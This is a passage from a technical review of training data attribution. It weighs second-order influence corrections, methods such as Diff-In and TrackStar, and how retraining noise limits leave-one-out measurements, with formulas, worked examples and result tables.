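Two terms are not enough for large shifts. In the earlier example of a margin that falls from 5 to 2, adding the curvature raises the predicted increase in loss from 0.020 to 0.050, which is still less than half of the actual 0.120 that GEX would measure.

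The average loss on a large validation set is an intermediate case. If the validation data resemble the training data, many of the individual gradients cancel, so the average gradient is small, though rarely zero. Second-order terms are therefore more likely to matter for the average loss than for the loss on one test example.

### A precedent in weight pruning

People who prune networks, removing weights that contribute little, faced a similar choice much earlier. In 1989 LeCun, Denker and Solla proposed Optimal Brain Damage, which expands the training loss in terms of changes to the weights. At a minimum, the slope of the average loss with respect to each weight is zero, so they dropped the first-order term. They also ignored interactions between weights. This left ½hw² as the estimated increase in loss from setting a weight w to zero, where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect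 to that weight.

Molchanov and colleagues disagreed in 2017, in work on pruning whole feature maps, the outputs of a convolutional network's filters. To first order, removing a feature map changes the loss on one example by the map's activation multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that activation. They accepted that these products average to about zero late in training, but pointed out that their absolute values do not. If the products follow a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Molchanov and colleagues ranked feature maps by this average absolute value, which needs no second derivatives.

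Optimal Brain Damage estimates the change in the average loss, where increases on some examples cancel decreases on others. The criterion of Molchanov and colleagues instead measures the size of the change in loss on individual examples, whether the loss rises or falls. An influence score for one test example is closer to the second criterion because it concerns a single loss, so changes on different examples cannot cancel.

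### Removing a group of examples

The case for including second-order terms is stronger when many examples are removed at once. Basu and colleagues note that, with n training examples, the second-order part of the parameter shift is of order 1/n² when one example is removed and k²/n² when k are removed. The second-order part is therefore no longer small when half the training set is removed.

Let ρ be the fraction of the training set in the group, and H_U the average Hessian of the group's examples. Their first-order estimate of the shift is

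a = 1/(n(1 − ρ)) · H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ, summed over the group

This is the sum of the individual shifts, enlarged by 1/(1 − ρ) because each remaining example now has more weight in the average. With the second-order correction, the shift from removing the group becomes

Δ ≈ a + (ρ/(1 − ρ)) (H⁻¹H_U a − a)

The derivation assumes that third derivatives of the loss are small. The correction compares the group's curvature with that of the whole training set. A random group has roughly average curvature, so H⁻¹H_U a is close to a and the correction nearly disappears. If the group has above-average curvature, the remaining examples have lower average curvature, so the parameters shift more.

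Suppose a one-parameter model has a quadratic loss, and the group makes up a fifth of the data and has three times the average curvature. If the individual shifts add up to 1, then a is 1.25 and the corrected estimate is 1.875. The true shift is 2.5, so the correction removes half of the error in a.

Basu and colleagues tested the formula on logistic regression by removing groups of 1.6% to 60% of the training set and retraining. They used a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points and the MNIST digits, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual effects, mainly for a misclassified test example. On MNIST, when they removed more than 36% of the images at random, the correction almost always improved the correlation by over 40%. The correction made little difference for small random groups. For groups drawn from a single class, which change the model in a consistent direction, it improved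 the correlation by at least 15% at every group size.

The benefit nearly vanished in a neural network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST. Both versions underestimated the effects of removing groups, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. One likely reason is that the formula ignores how the curvature changes when the parameters move a long way.

A single correction can also fall far short when a group supplies most of the curvature. In the previous section's logistic model, 150 identical examples keep the margin at 8 against a small penalty. Adding up the individual shifts predicts that deleting all 150 lowers the margin by 0.89. Including the next term, with the penalty kept at its original strength, raises the predicted drop to 1.68, but the margin actually falls by 8. Each term is 0.89 times the one before, so it takes dozens of terms to get close.

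The second-order formula also makes the most influential group harder to find. A group's effect is no longer the sum of its members' effects, so the k top-ranked examples may not be the most influential group of that size. Basu and colleagues treat choosing the group as a quadratic optimisation problem over example weights. On a synthetic dataset, the groups they found had larger effects than the top-ranked examples did, but they measured those effects with their second-order formula instead of retraining the model.

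Their score for a test example is g′·Δ, which is still linear in the test gradient g′. The method improves the estimate of the shift Δ but leaves out the curvature of the test loss, so a test example with a zero gradient still gets a score of zero.

### Diff-In

Diff-In, the method of Tan and colleagues, follows the effect of an example through training. Imagine two runs from the same starting point, one with z and one without, and let u be the difference between their parameters after t steps of gradient descent. To first order, one more step changes this difference by

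(η/n) g − ηHu

The first part is the push from z at this step, which only the full run receives. The second part arises because the two runs now have different parameters, so the curvature gives them different gradients. If g and H stayed constant, the two parts would eventually cancel at u = (1/n) H⁻¹g, which is the influence function's estimate. Following the difference step by step does not require a convex loss or a stationary point.

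Tan and colleagues rewrite both parts as sums over earlier steps. The difference u is roughly the sum of the earlier pushes, and the current gradient of z is its initial gradient plus the changes that training has made to it. To save computation, they replace the sum with its latest term multiplied by the number of steps t. The change in u at step t is then

−(tη²/n) (Hg + H_z G)

where H_z is the Hessian of the loss on z and G is the average gradient of a training batch. They average this over a few saved checkpoints, usually five. For the effect on a test loss, they multiply it by the test gradient at each checkpoint, so this score is linear in the test gradient too.

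The products of Hessians and gradients take little computation. For a small constant c and any vector v,

Hv ≈ [∇R(θ + cv) − ∇R(θ)] / c

so two gradient calculations replace a matrix that would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. Scoring 12 million image–text pairs took only about 2% longer than with TracIn.

The formula itself is less convincing. It omits the term (η/n)g₀ from the expansion, where g₀ is the gradient of z at the start of training. Without that term, the predicted change has the wrong sign in the averaging model. If θ starts at zero and rises towards 5, deleting the value 15 should lower θ, but g and G are both negative, so the formula predicts an increase. The paper's formula for training with momentum has a plus sign instead, so the experiments may follow a different convention from the one printed here. With either sign, Diff-In multiplies g by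 the Hessian, whereas the influence function multiplies it by the inverse Hessian, so Diff-In gives the most weight to directions of high curvature.

Tan and colleagues also prove a bound on the error, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of training steps T:

2T²ℓ(T + 1)C + T²b/n

Here ℓ limits how fast the gradient can change, b limits its length, and C is the farthest the parameters move from their starting point when trained on any subset of the data. By comparison, the bound for an earlier method grows exponentially. But both runs stay within C of the same starting point, so their parameters differ by at most 2C. Unless ℓ is extremely small, a method that always predicted no effect would have a better guarantee.

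The experimental results are stronger than the theory. Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 20 epochs, took the 30 examples that each method scored highest, and retrained without each one in turn. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual effects, together with the LDS.

| Method | Correlation on 30 top examples | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.328 | 0.009 |
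| EK-FAC | 0.354 | 0.042 |
| TracIn | – | 0.187 |
| DVE-INF | 0.629 | 0.214 |
| TRAK | – | 0.240 |
| SGD-INF | 0.665 | 0.241 |
| Diff-In | 0.752 | 0.271 |

SGD-INF and DVE-INF also follow an example's effect through training. Diff-In scored highest on both measures, and did so again with the Adam optimiser, where it scored 0.727 and 0.264. However, each method had its own 30 examples, so the correlations do not come from a common test. The paper also says that SGD-INF was too slow to run, yet reports results for it.

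The LDS results are a fairer comparison because every method has to predict outcomes for random subsets. Diff-In scores 0.271 and TracIn scores 0.187, which suggests that the Hessian products help. But Diff-In also weights checkpoints differently, multiplying by the step number and the square of the learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Hessian products.

Because Diff-In estimates a parameter shift, one can use it to delete data without retraining. Tan and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels or answers in four datasets and trained a model on each. They then summed the estimated shifts for all the corrupted examples, whose identities they knew, and applied the total to the trained parameters. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

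| Dataset | Trained on corrupted data | After deletion, influence function | After deletion, Diff-In | Retrained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.7 | 38.2 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet | 61.3 | 64.3 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7 | 82.5 | 89.9 | 92.3 |

On the language model, fine-tuned with LoRA, Diff-In recovered 8.2 of the 10.6 percentage points lost to the corrupted answers. The best of the other deletion methods reached 85.7%. Diff-In made this large practical gain by adding up individual shifts for a fifth of the dataset, without any of the interactions that Basu and colleagues model.

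The experiment, however, lacks a first-order baseline. Tan and colleagues excluded TracIn because it does not estimate shifts in parameters, but such a shift can be computed from the gradients it uses. Adding back the sum of ηg/n over the corrupted examples would undo their direct effect on the parameters without a Hessian. Without that comparison, the deletion test does not show how much of the improvement comes from second-order information.

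### Influence Distillation

*Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) includes the curvature of the loss to be lowered. Its method, Influence Distillation, uses a small set of examples from a target task to choose fine-tuning data for a language model. It gives each training example i a weight wᵢ and looks for the weights that would lower the target loss most after one step of gradient descent.

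Such a step moves the parameters by −(η/n) Σ wᵢgᵢ. Expanding the target loss to second order and dropping constant factors gives the quantity to minimise:

−Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ·g_T + (η/2n) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ gᵢᵀH_T gⱼ

where g_T and H_T are the gradient and Hessian of the target loss. The first sum rewards examples whose gradients agree with the target's. The double sum accounts for overshooting and for redundancy. Two identical examples contribute four equal terms to it, while two examples that do not interact contribute only two, so the second copy is worth less than the first.

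Without constraints, the best weights have a closed-form solution, but some of them are negative or extremely large. In a test with linear regression on CIFAR-10 images, these weights were useless after a single step because they fitted the current parameters too closely. Nikdan and colleagues therefore require the weights to be non-negative and add up to n, and they penalize the sum of the squared weights. With these changes, the weights worked better than equal weights and stayed useful throughout training.

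They then measured whether the second-order (curvature) term matters for a language model. Using Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, they calculated the first-order and second-order terms for 128 equally weighted instruction-following examples. The target was four examples from either GSM8K or MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The second-order term was generally negligible at learning rates up to 0.0001. Their own training used 0.00002, so they dropped the term from the main experiments.

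Without the term, the solution gives non-zero weights only to the examples with the highest first-order scores. A larger penalty spreads the weight over more examples, and they tuned it to select exactly the number they wanted. They also normalised the gradients, so the method selected examples by the cosines between gradients, and they used a fast approximation for most of the gradients.

That first-order version worked fairly well. Nikdan and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for four models and tested each on six tasks. Compared with random selection, average accuracy rose by 2.30 percentage points for Llama 2 7B, 0.77 for Llama 3.2 3B, 6.52 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.18 for Qwen2.5 3B. Almost all of the gain for Qwen2.5 1.5B came from one reading-comprehension task, where accuracy rose from 16.5% to 54.4%, and the average gain on the other five tasks was about 0.2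 points. Using the weights in the training loss did not improve on treating all selected examples equally.

Their measurement supports leaving out the second-order term for a small step of plain gradient descent, even with 128 examples acting together. The result may not extend to their actual training, which used AdamW, a variant of Adam. If AdamW moves each of 1.5 billion parameters by about the learning rate of 0.00002, the step is about 0.8 long. Plain gradient descent at the same learning rate would need a gradient of length 39,000 to take a step that long. The second-order term grows with the step, so the comparison should use the optimiser's own update.

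### How large the second-order term is

The scaling argument appears in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (Singh, Lucchi and colleagues, 2022), which uses influence functions to study how test loss depends on model size. Singh and colleagues write out both terms for adding one training example and conclude that the second-order term is negligible when n² is much larger than the number of parameters. A ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters easily meets this condition on CIFAR-10, where n² is 2.5 billion.

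Their paper also shows that the first-order term is not enough in one case, least-squares regression with many examples. They prove that a second-order estimate of the leave-one-out loss on the deleted example matches the exact formula, while a first-order estimate does not. The gap depends on the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly its label pulls the model's prediction towards itself. The table gives the squared error on the deleted example after retraining, as a multiple of its squared error before. The first-order column uses the exact parameter shift and leaves out only the curvature of the loss.

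| Leverage | Exact | First-order term only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0203 | 1.0202 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 19 |

In least squares with independent features, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by n. The first-order term is therefore reliable for self-influence when examples far outnumber parameters, which is a much stricter condition than the one Singh and colleagues give. A large network can have leverages near 1, as with the mislabelled deer, whose label the network learns mainly from that picture. Second-order terms may then change the size of self-influence considerably, even though they are negligible for most pairs of different examples.

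Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked at directions in which the second-order term should be unusually large. They wanted to find moments when a model suddenly learns a skill, so they split the change in each example's loss between checkpoints into contributions from different directions in parameter space. For a direction b and a parameter change Δ, the contribution is

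(b·g)(b·Δ) + ½λ(b·Δ)²

where g is the example's gradient and λ is the curvature of its loss along b. They chose the directions of highest curvature in the average loss, and expected that the second-order term could dominate there. In their measurements, the difference between the first-order and second-order values was small. They kept the second-order term anyway because it gives a better guarantee on the error.

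This is good evidence against a general need for second-order terms, since it covers whole intervals between checkpoints and the steepest directions. One weakness is that they estimated the curvature of each example's loss from the average curvature, scaled according to how much that example's loss had changed, instead of computing it directly. An example with unusually high curvature could therefore have a larger second-order term than they found.

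A general bound explains why small steps favour first-order scores. If the curvature of the test loss never exceeds β along a step of length s, the first-order prediction is wrong by at most ½βs². The first-order term has size s‖g′‖|cos φ|, where φ is the angle between the step and the test gradient. The error is therefore at most

βs / (2‖g′‖|cos φ|)

times the first-order term, and halving the step halves this limit.

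*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-step approximation of this kind. It trains one language model to write questions and another to answer them, and rewards the question writer according to how much training on each question is estimated to help the answerer on a target task. The score is the cosine between the target gradient and the update that AdamW would make for that question, so it accounts for the optimiser but not for curvature. The method raised the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model by over 20% on olympiad mathematics problems and on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. It also had the highest average among the methods compared in mathematics, general reasoning, medicine and coding. A first-order score can be a useful training signal, though the result does not show whether a second-order one would do better.

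The bound is weak when the step is almost perpendicular to the test gradient, because cos φ is then close to zero. Steps from unrelated examples are often almost perpendicular to it in a space with millions of dimensions. Second-order terms could therefore reorder the middle of a ranking, where the first-order scores are close to zero, without changing which examples come first.

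## The view that small scores reflect effects too small to detect

Deleting one example from a large training set may change a network less than retraining it with a different random seed. If so, a small score can be roughly correct, and no change to the formula will make the score match the result of a single retraining run. Good evidence supports this view in small networks, though random variation between runs does not explain every mismatch between scores and retraining.

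### How many training runs one effect needs

Let δ be the average change in an outcome, such as the loss on a test example, from deleting one training example. Let σ be the standard deviation of that outcome across training runs on the same data. The signal-to-noise ratio is δ/σ. It measures differences between finished networks, unlike the gradient noise scale, which measures differences between gradients within one network.

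To measure δ, one trains R networks with the example and R without it, then compares the average outcomes. If the runs are independent, each average has variance σ²/R, so the difference has variance 2σ²/R and a standard error of σ√(2/R). For δ to be at least two standard errors, we need

δ ≥ 2σ√(2/R), or R ≥ 8(σ/δ)²

If the effect δ is as large as the spread between runs, it equals two standard errors with eight runs per arm. If δ is a tenth of the spread, this takes 800 runs per arm, and if it is a hundredth, 80,000. With these numbers of runs, the measured difference exceeds two standard errors only about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below δ as above it. Doubling the number of runs raises the chance to about 80%. Wang and colleagues also warn that estimating a single deletion's average effect stably may take an extremely large number of runs.

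Sharing random seeds between the arms can reduce the number of runs needed. If two networks start from the same parameters and see the data in the same order, their outcomes may be correlated. With correlation ρ, the required number of runs falls to 8(1 − ρ)(σ/δ)², so ρ = 0.9 reduces 80,000 runs to 8,000. *LoRIF* (2026) uses this design to test scores on GPT-2 small. For each of 50 seeds, it trains one model on all the data and 50 models that each lack one randomly chosen example, for a total of 2,550 runs. The batch that would have contained the missing example has seven examples instead of eight, so the later batches stay the same. Without shared seeds, 50 runs per arm could detect only effects of at least 0.4σ.

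### When shrinking the scores does harm

Multiplying every score by 0.001 leaves the ranking unchanged. It also leaves the signal-to-noise ratio of the scores unchanged, because their average and their variation between trained networks shrink by the same factor. For example, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) corrected the overall scale of EK-FAC scores, which can be wrong by a large factor, and the LDS stayed the same.

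The covariance score of Kreer and colleagues behaves similarly. Its sampling error depends on how many nearby models one draws. If the losses on two examples have a true correlation of 0.01, detecting it at two standard errors takes about 40,000 independent draws, whether the losses typically vary by 1 or by 0.001.

Shrinking is a problem when a source of error stays the same size. Damping is one such source, because its constant λ stays fixed while the gradients and the curvature shrink. Suppose λ is 0.01. Example A's gradient has a squared length of 1 and lies in a direction with curvature 1, while example B's has a squared length of 0.03 and lies in a direction with curvature 0.01. Later in training, both gradients are 100 times shorter and both curvatures are 100 times smaller. The table gives the self-influence scores without the factor 1/n.

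| Stage | A, undamped | B, undamped | A, damped | B, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1 | 3 | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| Later | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |

Without damping, both scores fall by a factor of 100, and B's score remains higher than A's. With damping, B's score falls from above A's to about a seventeenth of it.

Limited numerical precision can also spoil a ranking by rounding small scores to zero, which makes them tie. The smallest positive number in half precision, a 16-bit format, is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the plain product of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ in the logistic model at a margin of 10 would be rounded to zero. Multiplying the gradients by a large constant before computing the products avoids this.

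Training randomness is different because it affects the retraining experiment. Rescaling a score changes neither δ nor σ, but adding training data changes δ. In the model that estimates an average, the effect of a deletion is proportional to 1/n, so a dataset ten times larger requires a hundred times as many runs if σ stays the same.

### Single deletions in small image classifiers

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether single-example effects can be distinguished from this noise. Their Bayesian approach treats a trained network as one draw from a distribution of networks that the same data could have produced, so the leave-one-out effect also has a distribution, with a mean and a variance.

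They used two datasets small enough to examine every pair of training and test examples. One had 150 training images of three MNIST digits, and the other had 500 from CIFAR-10. For each training example, they trained ten networks with it and ten without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They varied either the initial parameters or the order of the batches, and tested whether each effect differed from zero. The table gives the p-values for leave-one-out retraining, averaged over pairs.

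| Network | Training images | What varied | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional | 150 digits | Batch order | 0.025 |
| Two-layer convolutional | 150 digits | Initial parameters | 0.331 |
| Two-layer convolutional | 60,000 digits | Initial parameters | 0.761 |
| Two-layer convolutional | 500 from CIFAR-10 | Initial parameters | 0.692 |
| Vision transformer with LoRA | 150 digits | Batch order | 0.786 |
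| Vision transformer with LoRA | 500 from CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.777 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise often hides the effect of a single example, and that initialisation contributes more of this noise than batch order. They found few pairs with clear effects, but found some in every experiment with the convolutional networks on the small datasets. They recommend training several times to identify such pairs, and relying on influence scores only for those.

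The p-values are useful for comparing settings but hard to interpret as probabilities. If deletions had no effect and the test were exact, the p-values would average about 0.5, so averages of 0.69 to 0.79 are too high. One likely reason is that the two arms shared their starting points, while the variance formula compares every network in one arm with every network in the other. The formula therefore counts differences between starting points as noise, much of which a paired test would remove. It also treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 checkpoints with 50 others as independent, but this lowers the p-values.

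Nguyen and colleagues attribute the transformer's high p-values to its complexity. But the transformer had slightly fewer trainable parameters (597,514) than their three-layer convolutional network (620,362), and it started from pretrained weights. A pretrained network may depend less on each of 150 new images, so pretraining could explain the difference equally well.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how stable the scores were. On the 150 digits with varying initial parameters, influence functions had an average p-value of 0.352 and the plain product 0.363, close to the 0.331 for retraining, while the cosine had 0.003. They call the cosine's result overconfident because it gave consistent answers about effects that retraining could not reproduce consistently. Removing gradient size may therefore make a score more stable without making it more accurate.

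In the same setting, the average scores did not correlate with the average retraining effects for any method. The rank correlation improved among pairs with p-values of at most 0.05 but stayed weak. This is evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation, because if it were, scores should agree with retraining where the effects are clear. However, ten independent runs per arm can detect only effects of about 0.9σ or larger, unless shared seeds reduce the noise, so the averages were still noisy and some pairs probably passed the threshold by chance.

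### Effects on the distribution of trained models

A deletion can matter even when δ is zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ask how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs. They compare the distributions with and without the example using the difference in means, the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

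In a regression task with one input, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a neighbouring point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. This second point had the largest effect by Wasserstein distance, and comparing only averages would have missed most of that effect. On MNIST, influence functions also identified images that strongly affected the variance but only slightly affected the mean, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

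Mlodozeniec and colleagues then ranked 20 random removals, each of 10% of the training data, by their measured effects. The top tenth by change in mean and the top tenth by change in variance overlapped by 8% on a concrete-strength dataset and by 11% on MNIST. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10% on average. Measurement error may explain part of this disagreement, because they estimated each variance from 50 runs. If the outcomes are normally distributed, such an estimate has a standard error of about 20%.

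*f-INE* (2025) also defines influence through distributions. It measures how easily a statistical test can distinguish runs with the data from runs without it. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by 0.01σ, the best possible guess about whether a single run included the data is right only 50.2% of the time.

### Leave-one-out effects after averaging

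The strongest evidence that noise hides real effects comes from a leave-one-out experiment on the concrete data. For each of several examples, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network many times without that example and compared its output on a fixed test input with the predicted output. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged both the predictions and the measured outputs over hundreds of seeds.

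Noise alone can produce this pattern. If the predictions are perfect and δ is the typical size of the effects, the correlation with outcomes averaged over R runs is

1/√(1 + σ²/(Rδ²))

At δ/σ = 0.1, this is about 0.10 for one run and 0.89 for 400 runs. So ranking many examples takes fewer runs than showing that each effect differs from zero, which takes 800 runs per arm at this ratio.

The predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every training step. It uses the same recursion as Diff-In, but without the shortcuts. The predictions are linear in the deleted example's gradients, so first-order scores can rank single deletions well in a small network.

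Bae and colleagues attributed much of the mismatch between influence functions and retraining to the different starting point. In the concrete experiment, the networks trained with and without an example started from different random parameters, yet their averages agreed with the predictions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the result of unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, plus a possible shift along flat directions of the average loss. The proof assumes that the learning rate decreases suitably and that training reaches a local minimum, but it doesn't require the loss to be convex. In a smaller network trained on the concrete data, the flat directions hardly affected the predicted outputs.

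### One trained model or the average of many

Someone who wants to know why a particular model made a mistake may not care about other seeds. For this case, *MAGIC* (2025) fixes every random choice in training, so that the output depends only on the weights of the training examples. With no seed-to-seed noise, even a tiny effect is measurable from one pair of runs, provided the computation is exactly repeatable.

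Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that influence functions predict such individual effects poorly. Even with a fixed seed, a small change in the data can make training reach a different solution. Deleting an example can also shift the position of every later example in the batches, unless one leaves its place empty, as *LoRIF* does.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this with ten vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. In one version, they used each network's own scores to choose 5,000 images to remove before retraining it with the same seed. In the other, they averaged the scores over the ten networks and removed the same 5,000 images for all of them. Both versions improved on training with the full dataset, but the shared list gave higher average accuracy. If the scores had been accurate for individual networks, separate lists should have done at least as well. However, averaging also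 reduces errors in the scores, so a better method might still predict individual effects.

### Traceprop and fine-tuned language models

In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal (2026) reports a case where noise prevented any comparison between methods. The Traceprop tool stores compressed per-example gradients during training, which avoids a separate pass over the data afterwards. Nautiyal fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. The best LDS was about 0.07, compared with 0.065 for a competing tool, LogIX, and −0.014 for random scores.

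The noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest LDS possible given the randomness of retraining, was 0.167 ± 0.321. By contrast, Traceprop and LogIX both had an LDS of about 0.64 on a small transformer trained from scratch. Nautiyal's explanation is that a pretrained model relies on features it already has and barely depends on any one fine-tuning example, so there is little influence to measure.

The Pythia result is weak evidence for that explanation, because it covers one task and the ceiling comes from only ten subsets. The rank correlation between two unrelated lists of ten numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√9, or 0.33, and the ceiling is uncertain by about the same amount, so its true value could be zero or around 0.5. The experiment could not distinguish between the methods, but that does not show that the effects were absent.

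Two further tests on SST-2 each used 500 subsets and GPT-2 as the pretrained model. The table gives the highest LDS in each of Nautiyal's experiments.

| Model | What training changed | Best LDS | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | LoRA weights, from scratch | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M | LoRA weights | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| GPT-2 | LoRA weights | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 | Only a linear output layer | 0.47 | 0.00 |

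The GPT-2 result with LoRA supports the view that fine-tuning leaves a weak signal, since the LDS stayed low even with many more subsets. But the LDS was much higher in the last row, where a pretrained model was used on the same task and only a linear output layer was trained. Training such a layer is usually a convex problem, so different runs should end near the same solution and σ should be small. Large variation between runs may therefore explain the low scores with LoRA equally as well as small effects do. Nautiyal instead emphasises that the influence formula is exact for a linear layer.

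An example can have little effect on other examples but a large effect on its own loss. In a separate test, ranking examples by self-influence detected planted label errors with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for ranking by loss. Ranking by gradient length also gave 0.79, because it produces the same ranking as self-influence when influence is the plain product of gradients.

### Removing groups and averaging models

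A group of examples can have a measurable effect even when its individual members do not. Suppose deleting any one of 100 examples has an effect of 0.01σ. If the effects all have the same sign and add up, deleting the whole group changes the outcome by σ, which takes eight runs per arm to detect, compared with 80,000 for a single example. If the signs are random, the effects partly cancel and the total is typically 0.1σ, which takes 800 runs per arm to detect. The handwritten zeros among the frogs and airplanes are an extreme case of a group whose effects add up.

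The LDS benefits from this too. If 50,000 training examples have additive effects with random signs and a typical size of 0.01σ, the expected outcomes for random halves of the dataset vary with a standard deviation of ½ × √50,000 × 0.01σ, or about 1.1σ. A perfect method would then reach a correlation of about 0.75 with one run per subset, and 0.93 with five. With only 1,000 examples and the same effect size, the limit for one run would be about 0.16. Fine-tuning on a small dataset could therefore produce a low noise ceiling, although individual effects are usually larger in small datasets.

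*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates the noise in retraining from the noise in the scores, which depend on the trained network and sometimes on random projections. Averaging outcomes over several retraining runs reduces the retraining noise, and averaging scores over several trained networks reduces the noise in the scores. Adding more test examples helps less, because their outcomes all come from the same retrained networks and so have correlated errors.

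Averaging also helps find label errors. Nguyen and colleagues mislabelled 10% of their training images and ranked the images by self-influence. The share of errors found near the top varied widely from one trained network to another, so a ranking from a single network was unreliable. They also ranked the images by their average score over 50 checkpoints, and they recommend treating the scores as distributions.

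A group's effect does not show how much each member contributed. If 100 similar examples together change a prediction by σ, they may have contributed equally, or a few may account for most of the change. Telling these cases apart requires further removals with different combinations of examples. Adding up individual scores can be inaccurate for large groups, though second-order corrections sometimes help.

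## How the remedies compare when models are retrained

Normalising gradients and correcting for curvature can both raise the scores of well-fitted examples, so one remedy might make the other unnecessary. Earlier checkpoints have larger gradients, so using them might make both unnecessary. Retraining could settle these questions, but few studies change one thing at a time, and for the largest models researchers replace retraining with a test that needs less compute.

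### Curvature after normalisation

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a web collection of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their score, TrackStar, is the cosine between two corrected gradients. To correct a gradient, they divide each entry by its typical size, which the optimiser estimated during training. They then project the gradient onto 65,536 random dimensions and multiply it by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix of products of gradient entries that approximates the Hessian.

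The researchers added the steps one at a time to see which ones matter. The queries were 5,415 facts, written as prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". For each fact, every method selected ten sentences from the 19.6 million in Wikipedia abstracts. The researchers then took one further training step on each selected sentence, starting from the final model, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They did this because retraining the model for each selection would have taken far too much computation.

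| Score | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|
| Plain product | 0.35% |
| Cosine | 0.65% |
| Cosine with optimiser correction | 0.71% |
| Cosine with R | 0.85% |
| Cosine with both | 0.87% |
| TrackStar | 0.90% |

Unlike the method in the row above it, TrackStar also includes gradients of the test prompts in R, which reduces the weight of whatever all the prompts share. Curvature still helped after normalisation, but normalisation made a larger difference.

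When the methods chose from C4 instead, the plain product with the optimiser correction raised the probability by 0.04%, the corresponding cosine by 1.95% and TrackStar by 2.11%. Chang and colleagues found that scores without normalisation often picked long, irrelevant passages. They sum the gradient over tokens, and a C4 passage can have 2,048 tokens. Much of the gain from normalisation therefore probably comes from correcting for length, which is a separate problem from the low-loss penalty.

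Even so, the gain from normalising is surprising, because the effect of a training step is, to first order, proportional to the unnormalised dot product of the gradients. Normalising should therefore have led to worse choices on this test. Chang and colleagues conclude that it removes noise, and random projection is one likely source of that noise. With an ordinary Gaussian projection onto 65,536 dimensions, the typical error in a dot product is about 1/256 of the product of the two gradients' lengths. Suppose the test gradient has length 1, and a relevant passage has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.05, so it scores 0.05. An unrelated passage with a gradient 50 times as long has a typical error of about 0.2, which can easily rank it above the relevant passage. Using the cosine instead divides that error by 50, to about 0.004.

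The test may also favour cosines. Chang and colleagues trained with Adafactor, an optimiser that normally limits the size of each update. If they kept that limit, a passage with a very long gradient could not change the model in proportion to the gradient's length.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on curvature alone, from models they retrained. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate of the inverse-Hessian product and repeatedly corrects it, using the damped Gauss–Newton matrix to measure the remaining error. It usually converged in fewer than 200 rounds, while LiSSA, the older iterative method that Koh and Liang used, can need thousands. Stopping such a method after J rounds with step size α has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping constant. With α = 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, the added damping is 0.1, enough to suppress most of the contribution from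 flat directions.

They retrained on 100 random halves of each dataset and averaged the outcomes over several seeds, which took 1,000 fine-tuning runs for GPT-2 alone. EK-FAC and ASTRA used the same damping constant, so the comparison isolates the accuracy of the inverse. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. On two datasets of small images, restricting the scores to directions of high curvature lowered the LDS, which is evidence that the flat directions carry useful information. But none of these influence scores was normalised, and a better inverse might improve a cosine score less.

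In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about curvature. They fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on five image datasets with real labelling errors and scored each training image against the combined gradient of a validation set. They then removed the 5% of images scored as most harmful and retrained, averaging over five runs. They repeated the test on three of the datasets with a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, another type of image classifier. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

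| Score used for removal | ResNet-34 | Vision transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all data kept) | 80.90 | 68.87 | 60.91 |
| Plain product, final model | 82.27 | 69.28 | 61.55 |
| LiSSA | 82.05 | 69.07 | 61.58 |
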